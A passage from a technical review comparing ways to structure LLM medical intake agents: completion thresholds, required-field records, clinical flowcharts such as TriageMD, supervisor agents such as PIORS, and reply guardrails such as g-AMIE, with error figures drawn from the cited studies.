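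Some evidence supports setting the threshold high when the patient is not in danger. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* found that in non-emergency cases, models that asked more history questions tended to get better history scores. Using one threshold for every topic still makes little sense, because a vague answer about allergies is much more dangerous than a vague answer about childhood vaccinations. A language model's score of 0.85 also isn't a probability, and another model may score the same answer 0.7. A hospital could set each threshold by having doctors read recorded interviews and mark where they had heard enough on each topic, then checking the monitoring model's score at that point. It would need to repeat this whenever it changed the model.

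*Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (Reis, Henriques and colleagues, 2025) applies a threshold to the whole interview instead. Its system for emergency departments groups questions under ten topics, such as medications, allergy and family history. A language model judges whether the patient has answered each question fully. Software then divides the number of answered topics by the total and ends the interview when the result reaches 0.99 for a thorough history or 0.80 for a routine case. A cap on the number of exchanges ends interviews that don't reach the threshold.

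With ten topics, 0.99 means all of them and 0.80 means any eight. The system asks urgent questions first, so the two missing topics will usually be minor, but an interview could pass with both medications and allergies missing. Reis and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each topic as future work. In their evaluation, five doctors rated how easy the software was to use, so we can't tell from it how much the present rule misses.

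### Software checks for empty fields

A stage with required fields stays open while any of them is blank, so there is no need to decide how much information is enough on average. The agent can ask for the fields in whatever order suits the conversation, whereas a clinical flowchart also ties each question to the previous answer.

Chen and colleagues built a consultation system called Aegle that continues history-taking until every mandatory field is filled or the patient has said that the information isn't available. The system then freezes the record before it starts on a diagnosis, so that an early guess can't influence the questions. An intake agent could freeze the record in the same way before writing the summary for the doctor, which would let a nurse inspect the fixed set of facts behind the summary. The agent would need a way to unfreeze the record if the patient later remembers something.

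Aegle took 10.2 turns on average, about half as many as its underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2, took alone. The fields can't explain all of this reduction, since two simpler ways of prompting the same model cut the number to about seven or fewer. The *ablations* (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed) are more informative. Removing the structured record reduced the quality of the notes the most and made conversations longer. Replacing the adaptive questions with a fixed template from a standard textbook also made conversations much longer and worsened the reasoning in the notes, so a list of fields evidently works better for tracking what has been covered than for dictating the questions.

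*A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) describes the software side in more detail. ("Anamnesis" means medical history.) The prototype, Symptio, interviews outpatients in the waiting room. Its fields come from three checklists that clinicians already use. SOCRATES covers the details of pain, such as its site, onset and severity. The Review of Systems goes through the body organ by organ, and SAMPLE collects background such as allergies, medications and past illnesses.

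The record is in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that a program can read it. A shortened record might contain "site: right lower abdomen", "severity: 7", "fever: false" and "allergies: penicillin". At each turn, the software gives the model the current record and the patient's latest reply. The model returns its next message to the patient and an update to the record.

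Before accepting the update, the software checks that it is valid JSON and contains only expected fields, each with a permitted type of value. If any check fails, the software rejects the update, keeps the last valid record and asks the model to try again. After two failed corrections, it flags the case for manual review. This is a sensible default for any intake agent because it prevents a formatting error from erasing what the patient said earlier.

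A relevant field that is still marked "not provided", or whose content is too vague, triggers another question. The conversation ends when every relevant field is full or marked as unavailable. Zaitseva and colleagues call this criterion deterministic, meaning that the same record always leads to the same decision. Checking for blank fields is deterministic, but deciding whether a field is relevant to the patient, or whether "it hurts a bit" is too vague, takes interpretation, which a program can't do by counting fields.

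### A full field can still be wrong

Zaitseva and colleagues tested Symptio on 100 simulated outpatients and compared each finished record with a reference version. The record matched the reference on all three checklists in 87 cases. Symptio correctly recorded 2,365 of the 2,400 expected pieces of information, missed or misplaced the other 35, and added 23 unsupported ones.

All 58 errors were in the other 13 cases, an average of more than four per case. The researchers rated 30 as low severity and 28 as medium, meaning a clinician would have to correct or clarify them. They found no high-severity errors, but they had left emergencies out of the test, so there were fewer dangerous facts to get wrong.

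| Kind of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Omitted information | 31 |
| Unsupported addition | 18 |
| Stronger interpretation than the patient's words allowed | 4 |
| Reversed finding | 3 |
| Information in the wrong category | 2 |

In one case, Symptio omitted a measured temperature of 38.1 °C from the record. In another, it recorded a low-grade fever although the patient had explicitly denied having a fever. It also documented asthma in a patient who had not reported the diagnosis, and noted that a pain spread to the back when the patient had not said so.

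The software could not catch the reversed denial. "Low-grade" is an acceptable entry for fever, so the field was full, the format was valid and the stage could close. An error like this is arguably worse than a blank, because a blank prompts the doctor to ask. After a Symptio interview, the same small model, given a different prompt, rewrites the record in confident medical language without seeing the conversation, which makes the mistake harder for the doctor to spot.

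The model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models from 2025. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the completion rule still wouldn't detect the ones that remained. Zaitseva and colleagues didn't test Symptio without the rule, so its contribution to the 87 percent is unknown. They wrote the cases with help from GPT-5.5, and members of the research team reviewed the output.

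A builder can guard against wrong entries in several simple ways. The record should distinguish "the patient denied it", "the patient doesn't know", "the patient preferred not to say" and "nobody asked". If all four are recorded as "no" or "none", a doctor can't tell an allergy the patient denied from one nobody asked about. The model should also have to attach the patient's own words to each entry. A program can then reject a "denied" entry without a quotation, and a doctor who doubts an entry can check it in seconds. Numbers are even easier to check, since any number the patient typed, such as 38.1, should appear in the record.

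Reading the key facts back to the patient before the stage closes would catch many of the remaining errors. A question like "You have no fever and you're allergic to penicillin, is that right?" takes one turn, and the patient is the only person in the conversation who knows the answer. The software should generate the question from the record. If the model writes it from the conversation instead, the question may contain the correct fact while the record still contains the wrong one.

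The agent needs to be able to mark a field as "unavailable" so that a patient who can't remember the name of a pill doesn't get stuck in the stage. But marking a field unavailable satisfies the completion rule just as well as filling it, so the model can use the mark to finish too easily. A hospital should count how often the agent marks each field unavailable. If it does this for a third of patients when asking about allergies, it is probably giving up too soon.

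An emergency has to override every completion rule. None of the eight agents in the framework by Yu and colleagues is assigned to detect emergencies, and a strict completion rule makes this gap more dangerous because it keeps the agent asking about vaccinations while a patient describes crushing chest pain. The emergency action should therefore be available in every stage and should end the interview even if some fields are still empty. The software can pass on the incomplete record with the blanks marked. Similarly, if the interview reaches the turn limit, the agent should hand over to a nurse with a list of what is missing, and not present the summary as if the interview were complete.

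## Tying the conversation to a clinical flowchart

A clinical flowchart controls the interview more tightly than a list of required fields does. Each answer leads to a fixed next question until the patient reaches a recommendation such as "see your doctor".

*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a prototype that makes language models follow such charts. It advises people on whether to look after themselves, book an appointment or go to an emergency department, which is only part of an intake agent's job. Its 100 charts contain 930 yes-or-no questions and come from a family medical guide that the American Medical Association published in 2011.

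### One turn on the chart

TriageMD first asks for the patient's sex, age and main concern. Three agents, each a language model with its own prompt, then divide the work.

1. The retrieval agent picks a chart. A search program converts the patient's details and each chart's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the charts by how closely the lists match. The model then chooses among the top ten. If nothing fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical attention directly.
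2. The decision agent reads the patient's answer to the current question and labels it in four ways: whether it is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds uncertain.
3. The chat agent puts the next question into friendly language.

For example, the chart for a 35-year-old man with abdominal pain begins with the question "Have you had similar episodes of pain that come and go?" If he replies, "No, this is the first time," the decision agent records that the reply is on topic, answers the question, means "no" and is not uncertain, and the system follows the "no" arrow. Without a clear yes or no, the system stays at the same question. If the reply is uncertain, the chat agent tries to confirm what he meant, and if it is off topic, the agent acknowledges the remark and asks the question again.

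Once the labels are assigned, the chart determines the next question, so the decision agent never picks it. This enforces the order of the questions, but their wording depends on the chat agent following an instruction in its prompt not to add information. Liu and colleagues tested how well the system chose charts and read answers, but not whether the chat agent's rewording preserved each question's meaning.

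Repeating the question is a good default, but it has two problems. The first is that the charts have no arrow for "I don't know", and a patient who has never looked at a mole still won't know whether it has changed when asked again. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a third path, which could join one of the existing branches, ask a different question or refer the patient to a clinician. The second, more dangerous problem is that the decision agent may label an emergency as off topic. If the man with the stomachache ignores a question and writes that his chest now feels tight, he may just get the stomach question again. The system therefore has to check each message for emergencies before the decision agent handles it.

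### Choosing the chart

To test the retrieval agent, Liu and colleagues had four models each write 2,000 opening statements for imaginary patients, 20 for each chart. The retrieval agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, picked the right chart for 84.66 percent of them on average. The search program alone was right for 82.14 percent, and the language model alone for 78.40 percent.

The search program's top three charts included the right one in 95.29 percent of cases, but someone still has to choose among them. Liu and colleagues propose showing patients the three charts alongside the agent's own pick. That may work when the options are "headache" and "earache", but it is harder for a patient to decide between "general skin problems" and "itchy spots and rashes".

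Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the opening statement. It was 90.60 percent for GPT-4o and 79.60 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose statements tended to be more generic. All four models wrote from the chart's name and description, and the search program compares statements with those same descriptions. Real patients haven't read the descriptions, so their statements will probably be harder to match.

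The wrong charts also differ greatly in how much harm they could do. One imaginary patient, a 12-year-old girl, reported a strange, uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her anxious, and the agent chose the anxiety chart instead of the chest pain chart. Another patient, a man, had a fever, a cough, shortness of breath and a heavy feeling in his chest, and the agent chose "difficulty breathing". This counted as an error because the statement had been written for the fever chart, but many clinicians would prefer the agent's choice. A hospital running a similar test should have clinicians grade each wrong chart by what would happen to the patient.

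### Confident wrong readings

To test the decision agent, the same four models each wrote 40 replies to every question in the charts, or 37,200 replies per model. The replies came in five styles. Here is how often the agent made an unacceptable decision for each style, with sample replies to a question asking whether the patient is more than three months pregnant.

| Style | Sample reply | Unacceptable decisions |
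|---|---|---|
| Brief | "Nope." | 1.89% |
| Descriptive | "No, I just had a test recently, and it's negative." | 0.35% |
| Weak | "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible" | 0.31% |
| Uncertain | "I'm not sure. I haven't checked yet." | 0.47% |
| Off-topic | A remark about organizing a closet | 1.74% |

The overall accuracy was 99.10 percent. This figure counts staying at the same step as acceptable even if the agent misread the reply, which makes sense for safety because the patient gets another chance to answer. It therefore measures how often the agent avoided a wrong move, not how often it understood the reply. The agent stayed at the same step after about three quarters of the weak replies.

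The error that matters is when the agent confidently mistakes a yes for a no and sends the patient down the wrong branch. TriageMD cannot detect this later. In one example, the chest pain chart asked about recent chest surgery, a chest injury or severe coughing. The patient replied, "Yeah, a bad cough for days now," but the agent recorded a no. It had apparently read "or" as requiring a choice between the items, when any one of them should have counted as a yes.

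Brief replies caused more errors because they give the agent little information. If a patient answers a two-part question with "That's right", the agent can't tell which half the patient is agreeing with, while a longer reply usually names the symptom. One model also raised the 1.89 percent average considerably. Gemini Flash-Lite's brief replies had an error rate of 5.06 percent, against 0.53 to 1.12 percent for the other three models, partly because it often wrote an indirect yes when asked for a plain one. Without Gemini, the average falls to 0.83 percent, which is still more than twice the rate for descriptive replies.

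Some of these errors look harmless. The agent labelled "Absolutely" and "Uh-huh" as not answering the question, but under the system's rule it should then repeat the question rather than follow the wrong branch of the flowchart. Nearly all the off-topic errors came from replies that answered the question before changing the subject, such as "No, but the weather has been so strange lately", which is correctly read as a no. The test therefore probably overstates how often the agent would follow the wrong branch after these replies.

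The agent also misread some long, descriptive replies. When asked "Do you get little or no exercise on most days?", one patient began, "No, I don't get much exercise." The patient meant yes, but the agent recorded a no. Most errors with descriptive replies (58.6 percent) again involved "or" questions.

Better charts would prevent many of these mistakes. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a useful rule for building decision trees from guidelines: each node should test only one variable or threshold. Applied literally, the rule splits the chest question into three and lengthens the interview. *CPGPrompt* (2026), which works on written cases, instead has the model check each part of a complex node separately and uses software to combine the results. In a conversation, the agent could record "surgery: not mentioned, injury: not mentioned,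 cough: yes" from the single reply. One yes is enough for an "or" question, so the agent would need to ask again only if the reply left every part open.

### How errors add up over a conversation

Liu and colleagues tested single replies, but a patient has to get through a whole chart. If each error is independent of the others, the chance of choosing the right chart and then making no wrong move is

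$$P = r(1-e)^n$$

where $r$ is the accuracy of chart choice, $e$ the error rate per question and $n$ the number of questions. With eight questions, 0.991⁸ is about 0.93, so about 7 percent of conversations would contain a wrong move even on the right chart. Multiplying by 0.8466 for chart choice gives about 0.79. On these assumptions, roughly one conversation in five would go wrong somewhere, although both headline figures for the system are above 95 percent.

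| Case | Chart choice | Accuracy per question | Questions | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.66% | 99.10% | 8 | 79% |
| Shorter route | 84.66% | 99.10% | 4 | 82% |
| Patient gives only brief replies | 84.66% | 98.11% | 8 | 73% |
| Patient gives only descriptive replies | 84.66% | 99.65% | 8 | 82% |
| Patient always finds the right chart in the top three | 95.29% | 99.10% | 8 | 89% |

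The biggest weakness is in choosing the flowchart. Even if the decision agent made no mistakes, 15 percent of conversations would still start on the wrong one.

The figure of eight questions is an assumption. The charts average about nine questions each, but many patients will leave by an early branch, so a typical route may well be shorter.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, mainly because of the patients. Someone who answers the first question with "uh-huh" will probably answer the next seven the same way. When errors cluster like this, slightly more conversations are error-free than the formula predicts, but the remaining patients have more errors each. Models can also make errors cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones, although "thinking" models, which reason before they answer,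 do not. TriageMD's decision agent judges each reply against one chart question, which should limit the influence of earlier mistakes.

Other factors could make the true figure better than 79 percent. Two branches may end in the same advice, so taking the wrong one doesn't always matter. Some charts link to others, which can redirect a patient who started in the wrong place. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model, and a current one would probably read replies more accurately.

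Real patients, however, misunderstand questions, forget things and change their minds. Every repeated question is another chance for a misreading, but the formula counts each question only once. It also treats the charts as correct. An agent can follow a chart exactly and still give bad advice if the chart is out of date or leaves out a question that matters for the patient.

### Keeping the chart in software

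A simpler method would be to paste the whole chart into the prompt and tell the model to follow it. Liu and colleagues didn't compare TriageMD with this method, but two studies of other kinds of work made a similar comparison.

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested both designs in 703 simulated customer-support conversations. A conversation scored zero if the agent skipped, added or misordered a single action. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the whole procedure in its prompt and 0.717 when software gave it one step at a time. The two designs scored almost the same (0.871 and 0.873) when the customer supplied everything and all the tools worked, but the stepwise design scored higher when something went wrong. For example, when the customer left out required information, it scored 0.530, compared with 0.309 for the other design. Patients often leave things out, so this result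 is the most relevant to hospital intake.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran 15,475 trials of business procedures with four models. Releasing one step at a time raised the share of trials in which the model used at least half the expected tools from 76–95 percent, depending on the model, to 95–99 percent. It made the smallest model more accurate, but the three more capable models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. A model that sees only one step can't use a later step to correct an earlier one. A hospital that has to account for each decision may accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a predictable process.

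### Auditing and editing the charts

The best argument for flowcharts is that they make the process predictable. A clinician can review a finished conversation and see which chart the system used, how it interpreted each answer and which step followed. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for clinical guidelines, in which a language model extracts facts from the patient's record and a program without any language model follows the guideline, so identical facts always produce the same path. A wrong fact can still lead to the wrong path, so a flowchart log needs the patient's own words beside each answer, just as a record of required fields does.

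Clinicians can also change the charts themselves. TriageMD looks up the flowcharts during the conversation, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes the chatbot as trained on them. An edited chart therefore applies to the next patient without retraining. A hospital should still rerun the reply tests on each edited question, since new wording can create new misreadings.

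The charts would need substantial edits for intake. They end in advice on how urgently to seek care, and don't name a hospital department or collect a history for the doctor. Some end in self-care, which an intake agent should not recommend to an individual patient. Copyright also prevents Liu and colleagues from sharing the full set, so a hospital would need either permission to use it or its own charts.

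### Patients who don't fit one chart

TriageMD matches one main concern to one chart, but people often have several complaints. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) studied visitors to Symptomate, a public symptom checker made by their employer, Infermedica. The median user reported four chief complaints. A patient with chest tightness, fatigue, nausea and a rash would start on one of four charts, and the other three complaints would come up only if that chart asked about them. An agent could run several charts in turn, beginning with the most urgent, but the interview would become long and repetitive.

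The TriageMD paper appeared in *Nature Health* in April 2026 with the same main results, still from simulated patients. The closest evidence from real users comes from Symptomate, which uses a statistical model of diseases and symptoms instead of flowcharts. Visitors could choose between a fixed questionnaire and a chatbot, both connected to that model. The chatbot collected slightly more information, a median of 36 findings against 32, but took about twice as long, and only 54 percent of its users finished, against 73 percent for the questionnaire. Because visitors chose which version to use, the chatbot may not have caused the whole difference.

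In an internal check of 2,500 real messages, 73 percent of the symptoms that the chatbot's language model extracted were correct. Finding symptoms in free text is harder than reading a yes or no, so this doesn't contradict TriageMD's 99 percent. It does suggest that flowchart systems most need testing on real patients' opening messages, which determine the choice of chart. Clinicians did not review the Symptomate conversations, so the study can't show how often the advice was right.

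A hospital could avoid some of these problems by using short flowcharts only to decide how urgent a few common complaints are. A list of required fields could then guide the rest of the history. Buttons for "yes", "no" and "not sure" under each chart question would also prevent most of the misreadings, and patients could still type an answer when none of the three fits.

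## Adding a supervisor agent that gives feedback

Flowcharts and required fields control an interview through rules written in advance. A supervisor agent instead responds to the conversation as it develops, while only the intake agent talks to the patient.

PIORS is a useful example because Bao and colleagues published their supervisor's prompts. They used the supervisor only in the simulation that generated their training conversations, and the finished nurse model runs without it.

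### The two halves of the PIORS supervisor

After each message from the simulated patient, two models with separate prompts look for different problems.

One half monitors the patient's mood and whether the conversation is making progress. It returns a true-or-false flag and a suggestion. The flag should be true only if the patient has just expressed strong dissatisfaction, or if several recent exchanges were repetitive or produced no new information. The suggestion might then be to apologize, take a softer tone, simplify the questions or stop asking for the same information. Mild annoyance or one or two wasted exchanges shouldn't set the flag, and the suggestion then stays empty.

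That tolerance would suit a long interview better than the conversations in tests by Bao and colleagues, which averaged between 3.2 and 4.4 turns, depending on the model playing the nurse. Many would end before several exchanges were wasted, so the repetition rule probably mattered less than the dissatisfaction rule.

The other half keeps track of information:

1. An extractor picks out new facts from the latest exchange and adds them to a memory bank, a running list of what the patient has said.
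2. A suggestion generator compares the memory bank with the patient's real medical record and decides whether the nurse knows enough to recommend a department.
3. If not, it suggests what to ask next and which action to take, using the doctor's preliminary diagnosis as a guide.

"Enough" means that the nurse has obtained the main complaint and the present illness as completely as possible. Small omissions are acceptable, and the past medical history is optional. This standard suits department guidance, but it lets the supervisor accept an interview that never mentions drug allergies.

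The information half can suggest only two of the nurse's seven actions, "symptom inquiry" and "medical history inquiry", so it can prolong the questioning but can't advise the nurse to recommend a department, close the conversation or respond to an emergency.

The PIORS appendix has no prompt for the step in which the nurse may change its chosen action after the supervisor's advice. A model might use the advice to choose the final action, or the software might simply replace the nurse's action with the supervisor's, so anyone copying the design has to decide which to use.

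### A constructed conversation

The appendix includes the record of a 49-year-old woman whose routine examination found a cyst on her left kidney. The nephrology department noted a possible simple cyst and ordered an ultrasound. She had no high blood pressure, diabetes or drug allergies. The following conversation, written from her record to illustrate the prompts, is not one that Bao and colleagues generated.

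The patient begins by saying her check-up found something on her kidney and she doesn't know which doctor to see. The action selector chooses "department recommendation". The mood half returns false and makes no suggestion. The memory bank contains only "kidney finding at check-up", while the record specifies a cyst on the left kidney. The information half therefore suggests asking for the two missing details and recommends "symptom inquiry" as the action. The nurse switches to that action and asks, "What does the report say they found, and in which kidney?"

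The patient changes the subject. She says that her daughter booked the check-up and is getting married in October, and that she herself still has nothing to wear. The selector chooses "administrative question answering", which also covers small talk. Without the supervisor's feedback, the nurse might have written, "Congratulations! Is there anything else you'd like to know?" The supervisor's mood half still returns false because one wasted exchange is below its limit. The information half repeats its earlier suggestion, so the nurse returns to "symptom inquiry" and writes, "Congratulations to your daughter! Do you have the report with you? I'd like to know what it says about your kidney."

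Now the patient loses her temper. "It's a cyst, on the left. I've been queuing for an hour. Can't you just tell me where to go?" The mood half returns true and suggests apologizing and keeping the reply short. The memory bank now matches the complaint and present illness in the record, so the information half makes no further suggestions. The selector chooses "department recommendation", and the nurse replies, "I'm sorry you've had such a long wait. Please go to nephrology."

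This conversation went well by the supervisor's standard, but the nurse never asked about medicines, allergies, pain, fever or blood in the urine. The record doesn't mention the last three, so comparing the conversation with the record could not have led to a question about them.

### The supervisor had the patient's record

The information half could identify what the nurse had missed because it had the patient's true record and preliminary diagnosis. A live system may have records of earlier visits, but the record of today's visit doesn't exist until the doctor writes it. A live supervisor would therefore have to work out which unasked question matters without knowing the answer, which is much harder than comparing two lists of facts. The PIORS results can't show how well it would do this.

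When Bao and colleagues removed the supervisor in an ablation, the nurse collected less of the information in the record, but the supervisor had been reading that record.

Advice based on the record can also reveal facts to the nurse. The prompt for the mood half forbids naming a department, but the prompt for the information half has no such rule. If the information half suggests asking when the cyst was found, the nurse learns about the cyst before the patient mentions it. This made little difference in PIORS because the nurse already had the medical record. If an intake agent were tested without access to the record, these hints would make it look better than it is.

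*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how much access to private information can inflate results. The study ran 450 simulated social conversations per model in each set-up, on tasks such as bargaining over a chair. Pairs of models achieved their goals significantly more often when each could see the other's private information. This access was critical when two characters had to find a mutual friend, since each could read the other's list of friends. Intake resembles that task, because the patient has the facts and the agent has to find them. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, are old. Current ones would probably ask better questions, but they still couldn't see facts that the patient hasn't mentioned.

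### What a live supervisor can use instead

Maintaining the memory bank is easy because the PIORS nurse already has a module that updates a draft record after every exchange, with fields such as present illness and drug allergies. A live supervisor mainly needs something to compare that draft with in place of the true record. The examples below show what a supervisor might suggest after the kidney patient's opening message, using each of three possible replacements.

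| Replacement | Likely suggestion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of topics | Ask about medicines and allergies | Also includes topics that don't matter for this patient |
| Required fields | Ask which kidney, because the field is blank | A vague or wrong entry can look complete |
| Working list of possible diagnoses | Ask about fever, blood in the urine and kidney disease in the family | A poor early guess can distort the later questions |

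A program can find the blanks in a checklist or a set of fields, so a second language model is most useful for deciding which blank to fill next.

*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews simulated patients and uses a working list of diagnoses. Its "evidence gap" agent never sees the case description. In the first nine turns, this agent uses the conversation to name up to three general gaps, such as missing vital signs or laboratory results. From turn 10, it also sees the three leading diagnoses and names up to three facts that would help choose between them. The agent asking the questions then prioritizes these gaps.

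The delay is meant to prevent anchoring, where an early guess shapes all the later questions. Sanghvi and colleagues tested when the questioner should first see the candidate diagnoses, using an earlier version without the evidence gap agent. Accuracy differed by 18.1 percent between starting at turn 2 and starting at turn 10, and the version that started at turn 10 performed best. An intake agent can't wait that long, because the real participants in the trial by Tao and colleagues took only about nine turns. It could start using the candidate diagnoses once it has covered the main complaint and the safety questions.

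For intake, a list of possible departments may work better than a list of diagnoses. The supervisor would look for the question that best separates, say, nephrology from urology. This would also keep diagnoses out of the supervisor's advice, so the intake agent would be less likely to repeat one to the patient.

### Does live advice help?

The studies closest to this question come from counselling, and they found small improvements.

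In *CCD-CBT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that examines how a person's thoughts affect their feelings and behaviour. A control agent has to infer the client's beliefs and history from the conversation, and gives the therapist agent a strategy at every turn. Its inferences were fairly accurate, scoring 2.77 out of 3 for similarity to the true profile. Without the control mechanism, model-judged ratings of the therapist fell on all six skills, but only by 0.10 to 0.19 on a six-point scale. Liu and colleagues describe the loss as greatest in therapy-specific skills, although their figures show larger drops in general skills such as understanding the client. A supervisor agent can therefore help somewhat without seeing the true profile. However, the clients were models playing profiles with eight standard components, which are probably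 easier to reconstruct than a real person's history.

*AutoCBT* (2025) describes a counsellor agent that answers written questions with a single reply. It drafts an answer, then decides whether to consult any of five supervisors, each responsible for one principle of cognitive behavioural therapy. On 100 questions in Chinese and 100 in English, the supervisors' advice raised the draft's average score, out of 42, by 1.2 points in Chinese and 0.8 in English. Writing the principles into a single model's prompt had already raised scores by 4.2 points in Chinese and 3.7 in English. A hospital should try a better prompt before it adds a supervisor.

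The agents in AutoCBT also malfunctioned in two ways that could easily happen in intake. Some supervisors replied to the user instead of advising the counsellor, so the developers made each supervisor start with "Hello counsellor". The counsellor kept returning to the same supervisor, so the software now lets it consult each one only once per question.

Other multi-agent systems have shown little or no benefit on some measures:

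- *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent on 120 questions. One model judge gave the team a slightly higher quality score, 1.80 against 1.70, but counted almost as many answers with a critical failure, 16 against 18. None of four judges found a significant difference in medical safety.
- Chen and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy after simulated consultations, using the same underlying model throughout. The model scored 25.6 percent alone and 25.7 percent inside MDAgents, an existing multi-agent system. Prompting it to reason step by step raised this to 39.6 percent, and their own system, Aegle, reached 46.9 percent.
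- In MeDxAgent, three of the four added agents lowered accuracy when Sanghvi and colleagues tested them individually. All four together gave the best result, 10.3 percent above the baseline, so testing one agent at a time would have wrongly ruled out most of them.

None of these studies cleanly tests a supervisor that advises an intake agent. In the health check-up system, for example, another model merges the agents' answers. The studies do show that adding agents doesn't reliably improve results, and that safety may stay the same when quality scores rise.

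*AI Consilium* (2026) notes that adding agents usually changes several things at once, including the amount of computation, so a better score doesn't prove that the interaction between agents caused it. A fair test for intake would compare an agent that has a separate supervisor with a single agent given the same checklist and the same amount of computation.

### Every turn or only when needed

PIORS runs both halves of the supervisor at every turn, even when the mood half has nothing to suggest. Including the action selector and the reply, the system can make five model calls before the patient gets an answer. Chen and colleagues list delays from multiple model calls among Aegle's limitations, along with overlapping advice from its specialist agents. Aegle reduces the load by consulting specialists only when they seem relevant. It consulted an average of 1.4 specialists per turn, compared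 with 3.7 and 5.0 for two older systems.

A program can also decide when to call the supervisor. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), which is about general AI agents, describes a filter that doesn't use a language model. The filter calls a supervisor after an error, when the agent seems to be working inefficiently or when an output is very long. *Polaris* (2024) describes a system that talks to patients, in which specialist agents similarly join at trigger points, for example to check whether a patient is taking a prescription correctly.

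An intake program could call the supervisor in these situations:

- Two turns have passed without a new entry in the record.
- The agent is about to repeat a question.
- The agent is about to recommend a department or close the conversation.

The most valuable of these triggers is calling the supervisor before the conversation closes, because that is the last chance to find a gap while the patient is still there. None of these triggers replaces the emergency check on every message.

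The supervisor can also work in the background. *MimiTalk* (2025) describes a system for research interviews in which a supervisor analyses the conversation while a second model keeps talking. This shortens the wait for each reply, but the supervisor's advice may arrive a turn late. That delay is acceptable for a reminder about allergies but too long for a warning about a possible heart attack.

### Advice or orders

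MimiTalk's supervisor gives only loose advice. *SparkMe* (2026) includes a version of MimiTalk's interviewer prompt, which supplies the supervisor's guidance and then gives the interviewer "full autonomy" over what to ask. In Yu and colleagues' pre-consultation system, by contrast, the Controller chooses the next subtask and the Inquirer has to write a question for it.

Models often fail to use good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes experiments in which a model tried to solve a problem, received feedback from another model that had access to nearly complete correct answers, and tried again. Some errors persisted, mostly because the model failed to incorporate the feedback rather than because the feedback was poor.

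The effect of feedback also depends on the model's size. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports how often models fixed problems in earlier replies. On realistic examples, feedback raised the success rate from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. A small intake agent might therefore gain the most from a supervisor and still fail to fix nearly half of the problems the supervisor points out. Neither study involved patients, and asking a patient one more question may be easier than correcting a wrong answer.

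Binding orders avoid this problem, but they also force the agent to follow bad advice. If the extractor misses that the patient said "left", a binding supervisor makes the agent ask again. A hospital should make advice binding only where ignoring it could cause serious harm, such as when the patient describes an emergency or the agent tries to end the intake without asking about allergies.

The rest can remain advisory, as long as the software logs each suggestion and whether the agent followed it. Bao and colleagues don't report how often their nurse agent changed its action in response to feedback. If an agent almost never does, the hospital is paying for advice that has little effect.

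*First, Do No Harm* (2025) describes a supervisor for novice counsellors that quotes the problematic sentence, names the type of error and suggests a better response. An intake supervisor could use the same format, which would let a nurse reading the log quickly see whether the criticism was fair.

### When the two halves disagree

Suppose the kidney patient had lost her temper before saying what the report showed. The mood half would suggest simplifying the conversation and not repeating questions, while the information half would suggest asking about the report again. PIORS puts both suggestions into the reply prompt without ranking them, so the model has to choose between them.

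This conflict is likely because the information half cannot mark a fact as unavailable, so it can repeat the same suggestion until the mood half contradicts it.

The agent can often follow both suggestions by apologizing and asking one short question, such as "Could you read me the line about your kidney?" When that isn't possible, the software should put questions that could reveal an emergency first, even if the patient is annoyed. Calming the patient should come next, ahead of the remaining history, because an upset patient may leave. The agent can leave the other fields blank for the doctor. If the patient is still angry after one more essential question, the software should transfer the conversation to a human nurse.

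## Checking each reply before the patient sees it

A supervisor agent gives its advice before the intake agent writes, so it can't correct a bad sentence in the reply. In PIORS, for example, no component checks the nurse's replies before the patient reads them. A guardrail agent adds this check and can rewrite the reply itself, so the correction doesn't depend on the intake agent following advice.

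### Google's g-AMIE

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a system with such a checker. They call it g-AMIE, for "guardrailed AMIE". It takes the patient's history but leaves all individualized medical advice to a physician, who reviews the case later. A dialogue agent talks to the patient in three phases:

1. **Intake.** The agent takes a broad history and updates a summary of the patient before each reply. It moves on when it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a turn limit.
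2. **Testing the diagnoses.** The agent asks questions that help it choose between the possible diagnoses, without telling the patient what they are.
3. **Conclusion.** The agent summarizes what it has heard, asks the patient to correct or add to it, invites questions and explains that a physician will read the transcript.

The last phase can reveal facts that the first two missed. In one printed conversation, an actor playing a patient with stomach pain read the summary and only then mentioned vomiting something that looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding.

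The dialogue agent's prompt forbids medical advice, but Vedadi and colleagues don't think an instruction is enough when worried patients press for a diagnosis. A separate guardrail agent therefore reads every draft and revises any that contain advice, up to three times per turn. Anyone copying this design has to decide what to show the patient if the third revision still contains advice. A sensible default would be a fixed sentence promising to pass the question to the doctor.

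The guardrail's definition of advice includes referrals, so as written it forbids "please go to nephrology" and even "go to the emergency department now". For hospital intake, a builder has to add both to the guardrail's prompt as exceptions.

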